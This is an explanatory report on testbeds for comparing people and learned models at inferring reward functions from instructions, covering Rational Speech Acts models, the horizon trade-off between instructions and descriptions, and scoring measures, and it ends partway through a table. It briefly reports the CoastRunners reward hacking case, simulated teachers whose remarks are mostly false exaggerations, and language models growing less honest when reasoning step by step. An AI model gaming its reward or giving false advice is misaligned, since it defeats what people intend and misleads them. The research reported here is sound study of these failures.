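# Testbeds for comparing people and learned models at inferring reward functions from instructions

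## What is a reward-inference testbed?

A reward-inference testbed is a game or choice task in which one party knows how much each outcome is worth and a second party has to work it out, usually from what the first one says. Researchers use these testbeds to compare how well people and computer models do this. In Sumers, Ho and colleagues' *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a player steers a robot around a screen and picks up coloured shapes. Each shape is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, but the player sees only its colour and outline. A partner sees the points as well as the shapes, but can only type messages between rounds, such as "Top left would have been better" or "I think Yellow is bad". A player who uses the messages well collects the valuable shapes and leaves the rest.

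The partner who knows the values is the teacher, and the partner who steers the robot is the learner. The learner can be a person or a model.

### Rewards, features and policies

A reward function assigns each action or outcome a number that measures how good it is. A policy maps each situation to an action. Anyone who has the reward function and knows how the world works can in principle compute a good policy by searching for the actions that earn the most reward.

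Most of these studies assume a very simple kind of reward function. They describe each action *a* by a list of visible properties, written φ(*a*), with a 1 for each property the action has and a 0 for each it lacks. A second list, *w*, holds the feature weights, the numbers that say how much each property adds to the reward. The reward is then

R(*a*) = *w* · φ(*a*),

which means: multiply each property by its weight and add up the results. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use mushroom picking as their example. Suppose that green adds 2, blue takes away 2, spots add 1 and nothing else matters. A spotted green mushroom is worth 2 + 1 = 3, a plain green one 2, and a spotted blue one −2 + 1 = −1. A forager with these weights who finds all three takes the spotted green one.

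Because the designer chooses the features, a linear reward function can represent preferences that depend on combinations of properties. For example, a preference for spots only on green mushrooms would need an extra feature, "green and spotted". The robot game also uses combined features. Colour decides whether an object is good or bad and shape decides by how much, so a learner needs nine weights, one for each pairing of three colours with three shapes.

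### What words add to behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) named the main obstacle, degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. In the mushroom example, an onlooker sees the forager take the spotted green one and leave the other two. The true weights explain this choice, but so do weights of 1 for green, 1 for spots and 0 for blue, or of 0.1, 7 and −50. Setting all the weights to zero also fits, because then no choice is better than any other.

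For some purposes this hardly matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under a linear reward function the value of a policy is *w* · μ, where *w* is the vector of reward weights and μ is the average total of each feature the policy encounters, with later encounters counting for less. An apprentice whose totals match the expert's therefore gets the same value as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert, but not to find the expert's reward function. That is good enough for an apprentice who stays in the expert's surroundings, but a forager who moves to a wood where the mushrooms are all blue or red has no totals to copy and needs the weights.

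Words can supply them more directly. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) work with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. In their simulations, a preference can favour, oppose or ignore each of five features of the path, such as distance from the laptop, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding the one that ignores all five. A single curved path is compatible with many of them. If a learner takes "Stay away from my laptop" to settle only the laptop's weight, 81 preferences remain. If the learner also assumes that the speaker would have mentioned anything else that mattered, which linguists call pragmatic inference, only one remains. But a person who says only "Stay away" has not said from what, so Hwang and colleagues have a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, of the kind behind chatbots) compare the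 demonstrated path with the shortest one to guess what the person meant.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared teaching by message with teaching by demonstration, using pairs of people in a variant of the shape-collecting game. Some teachers could type messages, and others could only replay the level while the learner watched. The rule that separated good objects from bad ones ranged from a single property, such as colour, to complex combinations of colour, shape and filling. At the end, each learner stated the value of all eight possible objects. Learners who had received messages got more values right, and their lead grew as the rules became harder. Those who had watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

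In a second experiment, the researchers hid the colours and shapes from the teachers, who saw only which spots on the map held good objects. Teaching by demonstration was about as effective as before, but teaching in words became much less effective. Even for the simplest rule, pairs who used words scored below pairs who used demonstrations. An earlier conference paper, also called *Show or Tell?* (2020), had reported that demonstration holds up better than explanation when teacher and learner perceive different things. The advantage of language seems to depend on both people being able to see and name the same properties, which the coloured shapes allow and many real situations may not.

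Behaviour can also be more or less informative. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people act differently when they mean to teach, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learn better from these demonstrations than from someone simply doing the task. Even someone who means to teach can only demonstrate with what is present, whereas a mushroom guide who speaks can warn a visitor about a poisonous species that does not grow in that patch.

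### Instructions and descriptions

In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues distinguish instructions, which specify an action to take, from descriptions, which describe what is valuable. The instruction "Take the spotted green one" is formally part of a policy. It covers only the patches where a spotted green mushroom grows, so a learner who takes it at face value picks at random elsewhere. The description "Green ones are good" gives one feature weight, which applies in every patch but may not identify the best mushroom in the current one.

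Whether an instruction or a description is more useful depends on how long the learner will be on its own. The researchers asked 99 people to advise imaginary tourists, choosing each time between an instruction and a description. The advisers favoured instructions for a tourist who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for one who would go on to further, unknown patches. Almost all of them used both during the experiment. Teachers who are less restricted in what they can say also praise and scold, and a learner who hears "Good job" has to look back at what it has just done to work out which features the remark was about.

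The word "instruction" can also loosely mean any teaching in words. In the narrow sense, a learner can obey an instruction without learning anything from it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight". An assistant that only follows instructions books that flight. An assistant that infers preferences also uses the request to work out what the customer likes. The flight is expensive, so the choice alone might suggest that the customer likes expensive flights. But the customer mentioned the airline and not the price, so a preference for JetBlue is the better guess, and the customer might still rather pay less. Only the second assistant can use this guess the next time, when the flights on offer have changed and the customer has said nothing.

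Obeying an instruction sometimes gives the wrong result even the first time. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a woman who tells her assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A good human assistant would mention the rent before buying anything.

### The parts of a testbed

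The robot game has all the parts that a comparison between people and models needs.

| Part | In the robot game |
|---|---|
| Hidden reward | Point values that the experimenters tied to colours and shapes |
| Teacher | A person who sees the values |
| Channel | Typed messages after each round |
| Learner | A person or a model, steering the robot |
| Training levels | Ten layouts, with messages after each |
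| Test levels | A hundred other layouts, which only the models played |
| Score | Points as a percentage of the most a learner could earn |
| Human baseline | The average score of 104 pairs of people |

In this game, the experimenters give the teacher a set of preferences, called an assigned reward. The teacher argues for pink squares without caring about them. Because the experimenters know the assigned reward, they can check whether the learner inferred it correctly, which they couldn't do with certainty if the teacher expressed personal tastes.

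The comparison is only meaningful if everything in the table except the learner stays fixed. Person and model must face the same hidden rewards, levels and scoring, and above all must receive the same information. This last condition is easy to break. In the robot game, human learners saw their score after every round, but the models did not. The score gave people information about the hidden values that was not in any message. Sumers and colleagues kept it on display because it helped to keep people involved, and they acknowledge that it favours the human baseline. If a model finishes a little behind people under these conditions, it may be worse at understanding the teacher, or it may only have lacked the score.

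Live teachers make the comparison harder because they react to what the learner does, so a clumsy learner hears different remarks from a quick one. Experimenters can instead replay the same recorded messages to every learner, but those messages respond to someone else's mistakes.

The game itself must not reveal the reward either. Shah and colleagues point out that in many Atari games a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so programs that receive no reward and are driven by something like curiosity still tend to score well. In Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, a program given a constant, uninformative reward reached about a third of expert performance just by staying up. A learner could do fairly well in such a game without understanding anything the teacher said. The designers of the robot game guarded against this by changing which colours and shapes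 stood for which values with each new teacher.

### Why alignment researchers want such tests

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and a handwritten reward function is known to be a poor way of stating an intention. Abbeel and Ng observed that they could drive competently but could not specify how to weight following distance, speed, lane changes and other factors to describe good driving. The aim might be easy to state in English, but it was hard to turn into numbers that a program can maximise.

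The standard example of a faulty reward function comes from a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company trained to play CoastRunners. Most people take the object of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The fault lay in the reward function, so a better learning algorithm would not have fixed it. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) still warn, in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a badly designed reward function invites reward hacking, the usual name for this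 sort of exploit.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that programs should learn the reward function from their users. They divide the problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. A reward-inference testbed isolates the first part as far as possible by keeping the actions so simple that a learner who knows the values will have little trouble acting on them. Their proposal also depends on the explicit assumption that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They believe this partly because most people manage to learn each other's intentions. A human baseline measures how well people do this, at least in a small game.

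No single benchmark has become standard for this work. Yu and colleagues sort reward learning by whether the evidence consists of demonstrations, goals or preferences between outcomes, with no separate category for language. The relevant studies are scattered across three fields with different practices. Cognitive scientists build games like the robot one, recruit people for both roles and study how teaching works. Researchers in language processing tend to build dialogue tasks, such as Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses another, in which language models play the user, the assistant and the judge.

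In reinforcement learning and robotics, the teacher is often a simulation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) generates six kinds of feedback by computer. Its "descriptive feedback" is a number attached to a cluster of similar situations and actions, and contains no sentences. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does use sentences, but the researchers wrote them from the known reward function to resemble what a human client might say. A language model then judged which outcomes fitted them better. *GRACE* (2025) uses language models to infer a reward function from demonstrations and write it as program code. Such experiments can show whether a method recovers a known reward function, but they include no human learners to provide a baseline, so the comparison between people and models depends on a much smaller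 group of studies.

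## How can a learner recover a reward function from one remark?

Taken literally, a description specifies only one feature weight and an instruction specifies none. A learner can infer more from the same words by considering what else the teacher could have said. Researchers usually model this with the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It formalizes the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume speakers are cooperative and use that assumption to work out what they mean.

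### Literal learner, teacher, pragmatic learner

The framework starts with a literal learner, who knows only what the words mean. Write *u* for a remark and *w* for a possible reward function. If all reward functions were equally likely beforehand, the literal learner's belief after the remark is

L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ T(*u*, *w*),

where T is 1 if the remark is true under *w* and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. In words, the learner crosses out every reward function that contradicts the remark and treats the others as equally likely.

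The teacher knows the true *w* and chooses among the available remarks according to how useful each would be if a literal learner heard it:

S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(β · U(*u*, *w*)).

U is the remark's utility to the teacher. The inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably the teacher picks the remark with the highest utility. The teacher picks a remark at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best one when β is very high.

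The pragmatic learner works backwards from the teacher's choice, using Bayes' rule:

L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) · P(*w*).

P(*w*) is the probability of the reward function *w* before anyone speaks. A reward function gains probability if it would have made the teacher likely to make this remark. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) uses the linguist Judith Degen's description of the learner as reverse-engineering the meaning.

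Suppose there are two possible reward functions, equally likely, and the teacher can say only "spotted is good" or "green is good". Under the first reward function, these remarks are worth 1 and 0 to the teacher; under the second, they are worth 0.5 and 1. With β = 1, the teacher says "spotted is good" with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73, under the first reward function. Under the second, the probability is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e¹) = 1.65 / 4.37, or about 0.38. A pragmatic learner who hears "spotted is good" raises the probability of the first reward function from 0.50 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), or about 0.66.

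If spots add something under both reward functions, the remark is true either way and a literal learner stays at 0.50. A pragmatic learner rises above 0.50 only by considering the remark that the teacher did not make. The size of the rise depends on β, which represents how carefully the learner believes the teacher chose. From the same words, the learner would reach 0.84 with β = 3 and 0.99 with β = 10.

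### What makes a remark useful

In most Rational Speech Acts models, the teacher wants the learner to hold true beliefs, and U measures how much probability the learner gives the truth after hearing the remark. This leaves out relevance, because a remark about a passing cloud could be just as informative as one about an oncoming car to a friend about to step into a busy street. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* that the teacher instead wants the learner to earn reward.

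The simulations compared two kinds of teacher, using nine coloured shapes of which the learner saw three at a time. One teacher aimed only to give the learner true beliefs. It picked true remarks at random, and the learner earned an average reward of 0.54. The other teacher chose remarks to maximise the learner's reward from the three shapes in view. The learner then earned an average of 1.28, but only 36 percent of that teacher's remarks were true.

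The falsehoods were mostly exaggerations. The learners' choices are somewhat random, and a larger stated value makes them pick the option they think is best more reliably. For example, in a patch with one spotted mushroom and two plain ones, a literal learner with these simulations' settings picks the spotted one 91 percent of the time after hearing that spots are worth 1, and more than 99 percent of the time after hearing that they are worth 2. Exaggeration helps in that patch, but on other sets of three shapes the exaggerating teacher's learner earned 0.52, slightly less than the truthful teacher's learner. A teacher with more situations to cover has less reason to exaggerate. When the reward-maximising teacher had to consider all nine shapes at once, 53 percent of its remarks were true and the learner's average rose to 0.95.

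### The horizon

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues turned this breadth into a quantity, the horizon *H*. It is the number of choices the learner will make after the remark, and it measures the learner's autonomy. At *H* = 1 the teacher stands beside the learner at a patch that both can see. At larger values the learner goes on alone to patches that the teacher cannot foresee. The utility of a remark mixes the two:

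U = (1/*H*) · U_present + (1 − 1/*H*) · U_future.

The present part is the reward the learner can expect in the patch in view, and the future part is the average of that reward over all possible patches of three mushrooms.

The earlier patch, with its spotted green mushroom (worth 3), plain green one (2) and spotted blue one (−1), shows the effect. (The full game also has stripes, which take away 1.) "Take the spotted green one" earns a literal learner 3 here. But a spotted green mushroom grows in only a third of all patches, so the instruction earns 0.75 on average in future. "Green is worth 2" leaves the learner undecided between the two green mushrooms, for about 2.50 now, but earns 1.28 in future. The study's formula then gives these utilities:

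| Horizon | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.58 |

The instruction is better than the description at a horizon of 1, the two are almost equal at 2, and the description is clearly better at 4. The simulated teachers followed the same pattern across all 84 patches. In a patch where the spotted red mushroom was the best, a teacher with a short horizon recommended it, a teacher with a somewhat longer horizon warned against blue, and a teacher with a long horizon recommended green, although the patch had no green mushrooms. Instructions have more of an advantage in larger patches, because one description often cannot identify the best of many mushrooms.

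A pragmatic learner who knows the horizon can put this utility into the teacher's equation and invert it. A learner who doesn't know the horizon can consider several, work out how likely the teacher would have been to make the remark under each, and add up the results. The kind of remark also gives evidence about the horizon. An instruction suggests the teacher was thinking only of this patch, so the learner should be careful about generalising from it, whereas a description suggests the teacher had later patches in mind.

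### A stated reward as evidence

The mushroom study takes this inversion from work on reward functions that engineers write by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through it.

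Their alternative assumes that a designer tends to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Alice's training environment had no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The fact that she wrote one that ignores lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. The robot stays uncertain about whether she does, and if it also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

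Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to a speaker and the robot to a pragmatic listener. Sumers and colleagues reverse the comparison and treat each remark as a rough reward function expressed in words. Inverse reward design assumes the training environment is known, but a learner who hears a remark has to guess which situations the teacher was thinking of.

### What people said to the tourists

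The experiment with the imaginary tourists tested this theory. Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, for 2,772 remarks in all. Each tourist faced the patch in view and then zero, one or three unknown patches (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). The guides chose their remarks from menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and never saw what the tourists did with the advice.

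The researchers then gave every remark to five simulated learners and calculated the average reward each would get over all possible patches. The highest possible average is 1.75. They also had the learners start from the remark and make 25 choices by trial and error, and measured regret, the total reward lost by not always picking the best mushroom.

| Learner | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
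|---|---|---|
| No remark, trial and error only | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every learner did better with a remark than without one, and the pragmatic learners did better than the literal one. The learner that had to infer the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that knew it, and slightly worse on regret. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are weak evidence because the researchers chose β = 3 by trying values from 1 to 10 on these same remarks, and at β = 2 the two learners tie at 0.93. It is safer to conclude that not knowing the horizon barely hurts a learner's performance, provided that it treats the horizon as unknown.

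The advantage of pragmatic inference came entirely from instructions. The learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal learner on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. A learner that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, more than any learner in the table. The choice of remark mattered more than how the learner interpreted it. A literal learner who always heard "Green is worth 2" would earn 1.28, well above what the best pragmatic learner earned from the remarks people actually chose.

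People took part in this experiment only as teachers, and every learner in the table is a program. The 0.94 shows that pragmatic inference beats literal interpretation in this game, but it can't be compared with human performance because nobody gave the 2,772 remarks to human tourists. Two other studies in this report do include human learners: the robot game, which has a simpler, heuristic pragmatic learner, and Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, which has a mixed model of the teacher.

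### Truth and usefulness

The pragmatic learner probably did worse on descriptions because it was built to expect a teacher who exaggerates when that would earn the tourist more. Given the description "spotted is worth 1", it still treats a true value of 2 as quite possible. The human guides almost always chose true descriptions, even where a false one would have earned the tourist more.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, followed this up with a game in which a remark could be true but useless or false but useful. When truth and usefulness conflicted, people traded them off by degrees and gave neither strict priority. A teacher model for human remarks therefore needs a term for truth as well as one for reward.

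Language models can also act as teachers. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) tested GPT-4-generation models in the same kind of game. Training on human ratings made them both more honest and more helpful, but having them reason step by step before answering shifted them towards helpfulness, often making them less honest. A learner calibrated on human teachers could therefore misjudge language models as teachers.

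### Assuming the wrong kind of teacher

A learner can become overconfident if it wrongly assumes that a person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines a robot that learns from watching a person who may or may not be trying to teach it. Suppose the robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but doesn't know about grass. If grass is also fine, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person was simply walking, and it initially considered both answers equally likely, it puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes the person was teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

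Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and robot share the same payoff. Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. Their argument starts with a person who simply acts and a robot that correctly assumes so. If the person begins to teach, the result can only stay the same or improve, because the person is adapting to that robot. If instead the robot begins to assume teaching while the person acts as before, the result can only stay the same or get worse, because the robot was already responding in the best way.

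The researchers also tested the robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people in a grid world with eight possible reward functions. In half of the experiment, people earned a bonus based on what a later learner would do. The robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who were not teaching, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, it had no advantage with people who were teaching. Only 70 percent of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the non-teaching one. That explains part of the shortfall, but in simulations this mixture reduced the robot's accuracy only to 90 percent, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

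Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. It may be more accurate on actions that already had only one explanation, but wrong about the ambiguous actions that decide the inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, the reward error consistently shrank as the model came closer to real behaviour, although in the worst case a tiny error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

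In the mushroom game, the corresponding mistake is to overestimate the teacher's horizon. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a workshop paper that preceded the mushroom study, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated teachers who cared only about the patch in view. Pragmatic learners who assumed a longer horizon generalised too far and earned less than a literal learner. Learners who inferred the horizon along with the reward drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the loss.

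With the human guides, even the learners that assumed a fixed horizon beat the literal one. This does not contradict Milli and Dragan, because the two studies use "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers a reward function from what it sees. The literal mushroom learner infers nothing from an instruction and picks at random when the named mushroom is missing, so it is easy to beat. The pragmatic learner that assumes a horizon of 1 is a closer counterpart to Milli and Dragan's cautious robot, and its caution lowered its score to 0.83, compared with 0.94 for the learner that did not assume a fixed horizon.

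Caution can also make a robot miss what a person is implying. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person communicates by placing toy blocks. Two blocks are stacked and two remain. One goal needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person with the first goal puts a block at the side, which suits either goal. If the robot began with a belief of 0.2 in the first goal, literal inference raises it only to 0.33, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. When the starting belief is below one third, the person can do nothing in that turn to prevent this. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone with the second goal would have placed the block on top, which would have been unambiguous, and becomes certain of the first. However, this certainty holds in the limit of a perfectly rational person, and the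 test was a simulation, so the result does not rebut Milli and Dragan's evidence about how real people behave.

### From menus to free speech

The teacher's equation compares the remark with everything else the teacher could have said. In the mushroom experiment, the teacher chose from 25 remarks. No one can list every possible remark in ordinary conversation, so researchers have used language models to help.

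One approach keeps the framework's structure and uses a language model to supply the probabilities. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a model to score how likely a person with a given goal would be to say a particular sentence, and combines this with the person's actions. The system identified goals much more accurately than literal instruction following or GPT-4V, a multimodal model, and its judgements correlated strongly with those of human raters. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) found that language models interpreted figures of speech more as people do when the researchers used them within the three steps than when the models answered directly. The models were weakest at the middle step, estimating what a speaker would say.

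Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) skip the middle step in *QuickLAP* because they consider it infeasible to model how people produce free speech. Their system learns a driver's feature weights from a nudge of the steering wheel and a spoken comment. A language model identifies the features the comment is about, proposes a change to their weights and outputs its confidence. The system treats the proposal as a noisy measurement of what the driver wants and relies more on the nudge when confidence is low.

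Simulated drivers named the features directly in their comments, and learning from their words alone worked about as well as learning from words and nudges together. With 15 ordinary people at a real steering wheel, combining the two gave significantly lower error than using either alone. These people often gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which name no feature, so the learner has to infer the reason.

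## How is play on a level turned into a score?

In the robot game, a learner ends each round with a number of points. One level may offer 30 points and another only 15, so Sumers and colleagues compare the points with the most a learner could have earned on that level:

normalised score = 100 × points earned / highest possible points.

The robot has time to reach only one corner of the screen, where five objects lie. If the good objects in the best corner are worth 20 points in total and the learner collects 9, the normalised score is 45. A learner who picks up enough bad objects scores below zero.

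Regret measures the same loss in points. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines it as what a learner loses, under the true reward function *R*, by following the policy that would be best under another reward function *R̂*:

regret = V(best policy for *R*) − V(best policy for *R̂*),

where V is the value of a policy under *R*. On a level with a maximum of *M* points, the normalised score is 100 × (1 − regret / *M*). A total such as the 9.42 that Sumers and colleagues reported for mushroom picking means little to anyone who doesn't know what the mushrooms were worth.

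Both measures penalize a mistake more when it loses more points, but neither shows what the learner believed. For example, a learner who thinks pink squares are worth 3 points when they are worth 9 loses nothing on a level where it goes to the correct corner anyway.

Lin and colleagues use held-out accuracy, which tests the inferred reward function on choices that the teacher never discussed. They take the model's average estimate of the eight feature weights, generate 1,000 random sets of three flights and count the matches:

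held-out accuracy = sets where the inferred and true reward functions pick the same flight / 1,000.

Guessing gives a score of about 33 percent. Lin and colleagues calculated that a learner who knew one randomly chosen weight exactly, and nothing about the other seven, would score 43 percent. Knowing four weights would raise the score to 64.7 percent, so 60 percent is a better score than it seems.

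Held-out accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If three flights are worth 3, 2.9 and −4 to the customer, booking the second is as wrong as booking the third, although the regret is 0.1 for the second and 7 for the third. The measure is also awkward to apply to people, because they don't write down eight weights that a computer can test. The human assistants in this study chose from one new set of flights at a time.

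### Distance from the true weights

Lin and colleagues also measure how far the inferred weights are from the true ones, using the ordinary straight-line distance,

distance = √( Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)² ),

where wᵢ is the true weight of feature *i* and ŵᵢ is the learner's estimate. This doesn't depend on which flights happen to be on offer. It can, however, rank learners in the wrong order. Take the mushroom weights of 2 for green, −2 for blue and 1 for spots. A learner who infers 4, −4 and 2 is at a distance of 3 but makes every choice correctly, because doubling all the weights changes no ranking. A learner who infers 1, −2 and 2 is at a distance of only 1.41, yet prefers a spotted red mushroom (worth 1) to a plain green one (worth 2).

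Theorists have proposed distances that remove such irrelevant differences before comparing two reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced one called EPIC and proved that as it shrinks to zero, so does the regret of the policy that is best under the inferred reward function. *STARC* (2023) argues that this guarantee covers only optimal policies, and that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret over all pairs of policies. It proposes a family of distances that gives both bounds and tracked worst-case regret more closely in experiments. Unlike EPIC, these distances require knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

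According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank policies in approximately the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in approximately the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a learner whose answer is 0.45 from the true reward function has done little better than one who picked a reward function at random.

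### Lives and learning curves

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly people and models improve, whereas the measures so far describe how good a learner is at one moment. It used ten simple video games whose rules and goals the players had to discover. In some conditions, players also had written advice from an earlier player. Each game has four levels. Players had 15 lives, lost one whenever they failed a level, and moved on only after winning. The basic score is the share of levels completed within a given number of lives.

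This scoring method rewards players who work out what is deadly and what wins before their lives run out. It ignores everything that happens within a life, so a player who almost wins loses as much as one who walks into the first hazard. Some of the games also require quick reactions, so a player who understands the rules perfectly can still die.

Two players may both finish all four levels, one on the second life and the other on the tenth. Colas and colleagues capture this difference with a normalised area under the learning curve, which runs from 0 to 1. If c(*i*) is the share of levels completed by the end of life *i*, the simplest version for a budget of *N* lives is

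nAUC = (c(1) + c(2) + … + c(*N*)) / *N*.

A high value requires both fast and complete learning, but a middling value is ambiguous. With ten lives, a player who wins two of the four levels on the first life and never wins another gets 0.5, and so does a player who wins nothing for five lives and then wins all four levels on the sixth. Only the second player has mastered the game, so the curve is worth printing alongside the area under it.

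### Learning, or an easier level?

A learning curve plots scores against lessons, but each lesson usually comes with a new level, so a rise in scores can mean that the learner has improved or that the new level is easier. In the robot game, scores rose until level 6, where learners did badly, probably because that level was harder. Teachers had been moving from descriptions to praise as the learners improved, and the poor scores also reversed that trend.

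Experimenters can shuffle the levels so that each one comes early for some learners and late for others. Differences in difficulty then average out across the group, though each person's learning curve is still uneven. Shuffling is impossible where later levels build on earlier ones, as they often do in video games. Colas and colleagues instead gave each person a random five of the ten games and compared conditions with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each game.

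Another remedy is to test the learner on the same levels after every lesson. Sumers and colleagues did this with their models, which played 100 fixed test levels after each update. Every point on the learning curve uses the same levels, so a rise can only come from the lessons. A program can take such a test without learning from it or getting tired. If a person took it after each of ten lessons, at eight seconds per level, it would add more than two hours of play.

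The live experiment, in which people taught the models, had no such test levels. Sumers and colleagues analysed it with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates general trends while allowing each pair of teacher and learner to be better or worse overall. In simplified form,

score = b₀ + b₁*t* + *m* + b₂*v* + b₃*vt* + *u* + error.

Here *t* is the lesson number, *m* is the effect of learner type, and *v* is 1 for a live teacher and 0 for replayed messages. Each pair has its own offset, *u*, so that one unusually articulate teacher is not mistaken for a trend.

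This equation has no term for the level. A researcher can add one, but it separates learning from difficulty only if the order of the levels varies. If level 6 always comes sixth, a general drift towards easier levels looks exactly like learning. The positive b₁ that Sumers and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence of learning than its very small p-value suggests. Their comparisons between learners are more reliable, because a hard level lowers the scores of everyone who plays it. The same is true of b₃, which measures whether live teaching helps more as the lessons go on.

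### Counting actions against a human baseline

Researchers can also correct for difficulty by dividing a player's result on each level by what people needed on that level. The ARC Prize Foundation does this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no teacher and no stated goal. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), is modelled on a measure from robot navigation that accounts for both whether the robot arrives and the length of its path.

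The current rule is in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. An action is any command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning steps, tool calls and other internal operations do not count. The human baseline for a level is the "upper median" of first-time players, ranked by how few actions they used: third place if four people completed the level, and also third if five did. If the baseline is *h* actions and the player takes *a*, then

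level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²).

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25 on the level, and one who needs ten times as many scores 0.01. An uncompleted level scores 0. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a player who completes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent. The final RHAE is the average of the scores for all games.

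Sources differ slightly on how the score is capped. The equation in the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115 percent. *OPINE-World* (2026) gives the rule behind the official scorecards, which applies the cap after squaring. Under that rule, a player earns the maximum by using about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline.

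Three levels are enough to see what the weights do. Suppose the human baselines are 10, 20 and 40 actions.

| Level | Baseline | A's actions | A's score | B's actions | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Plain average | | | 0.75 | | 0.75 |
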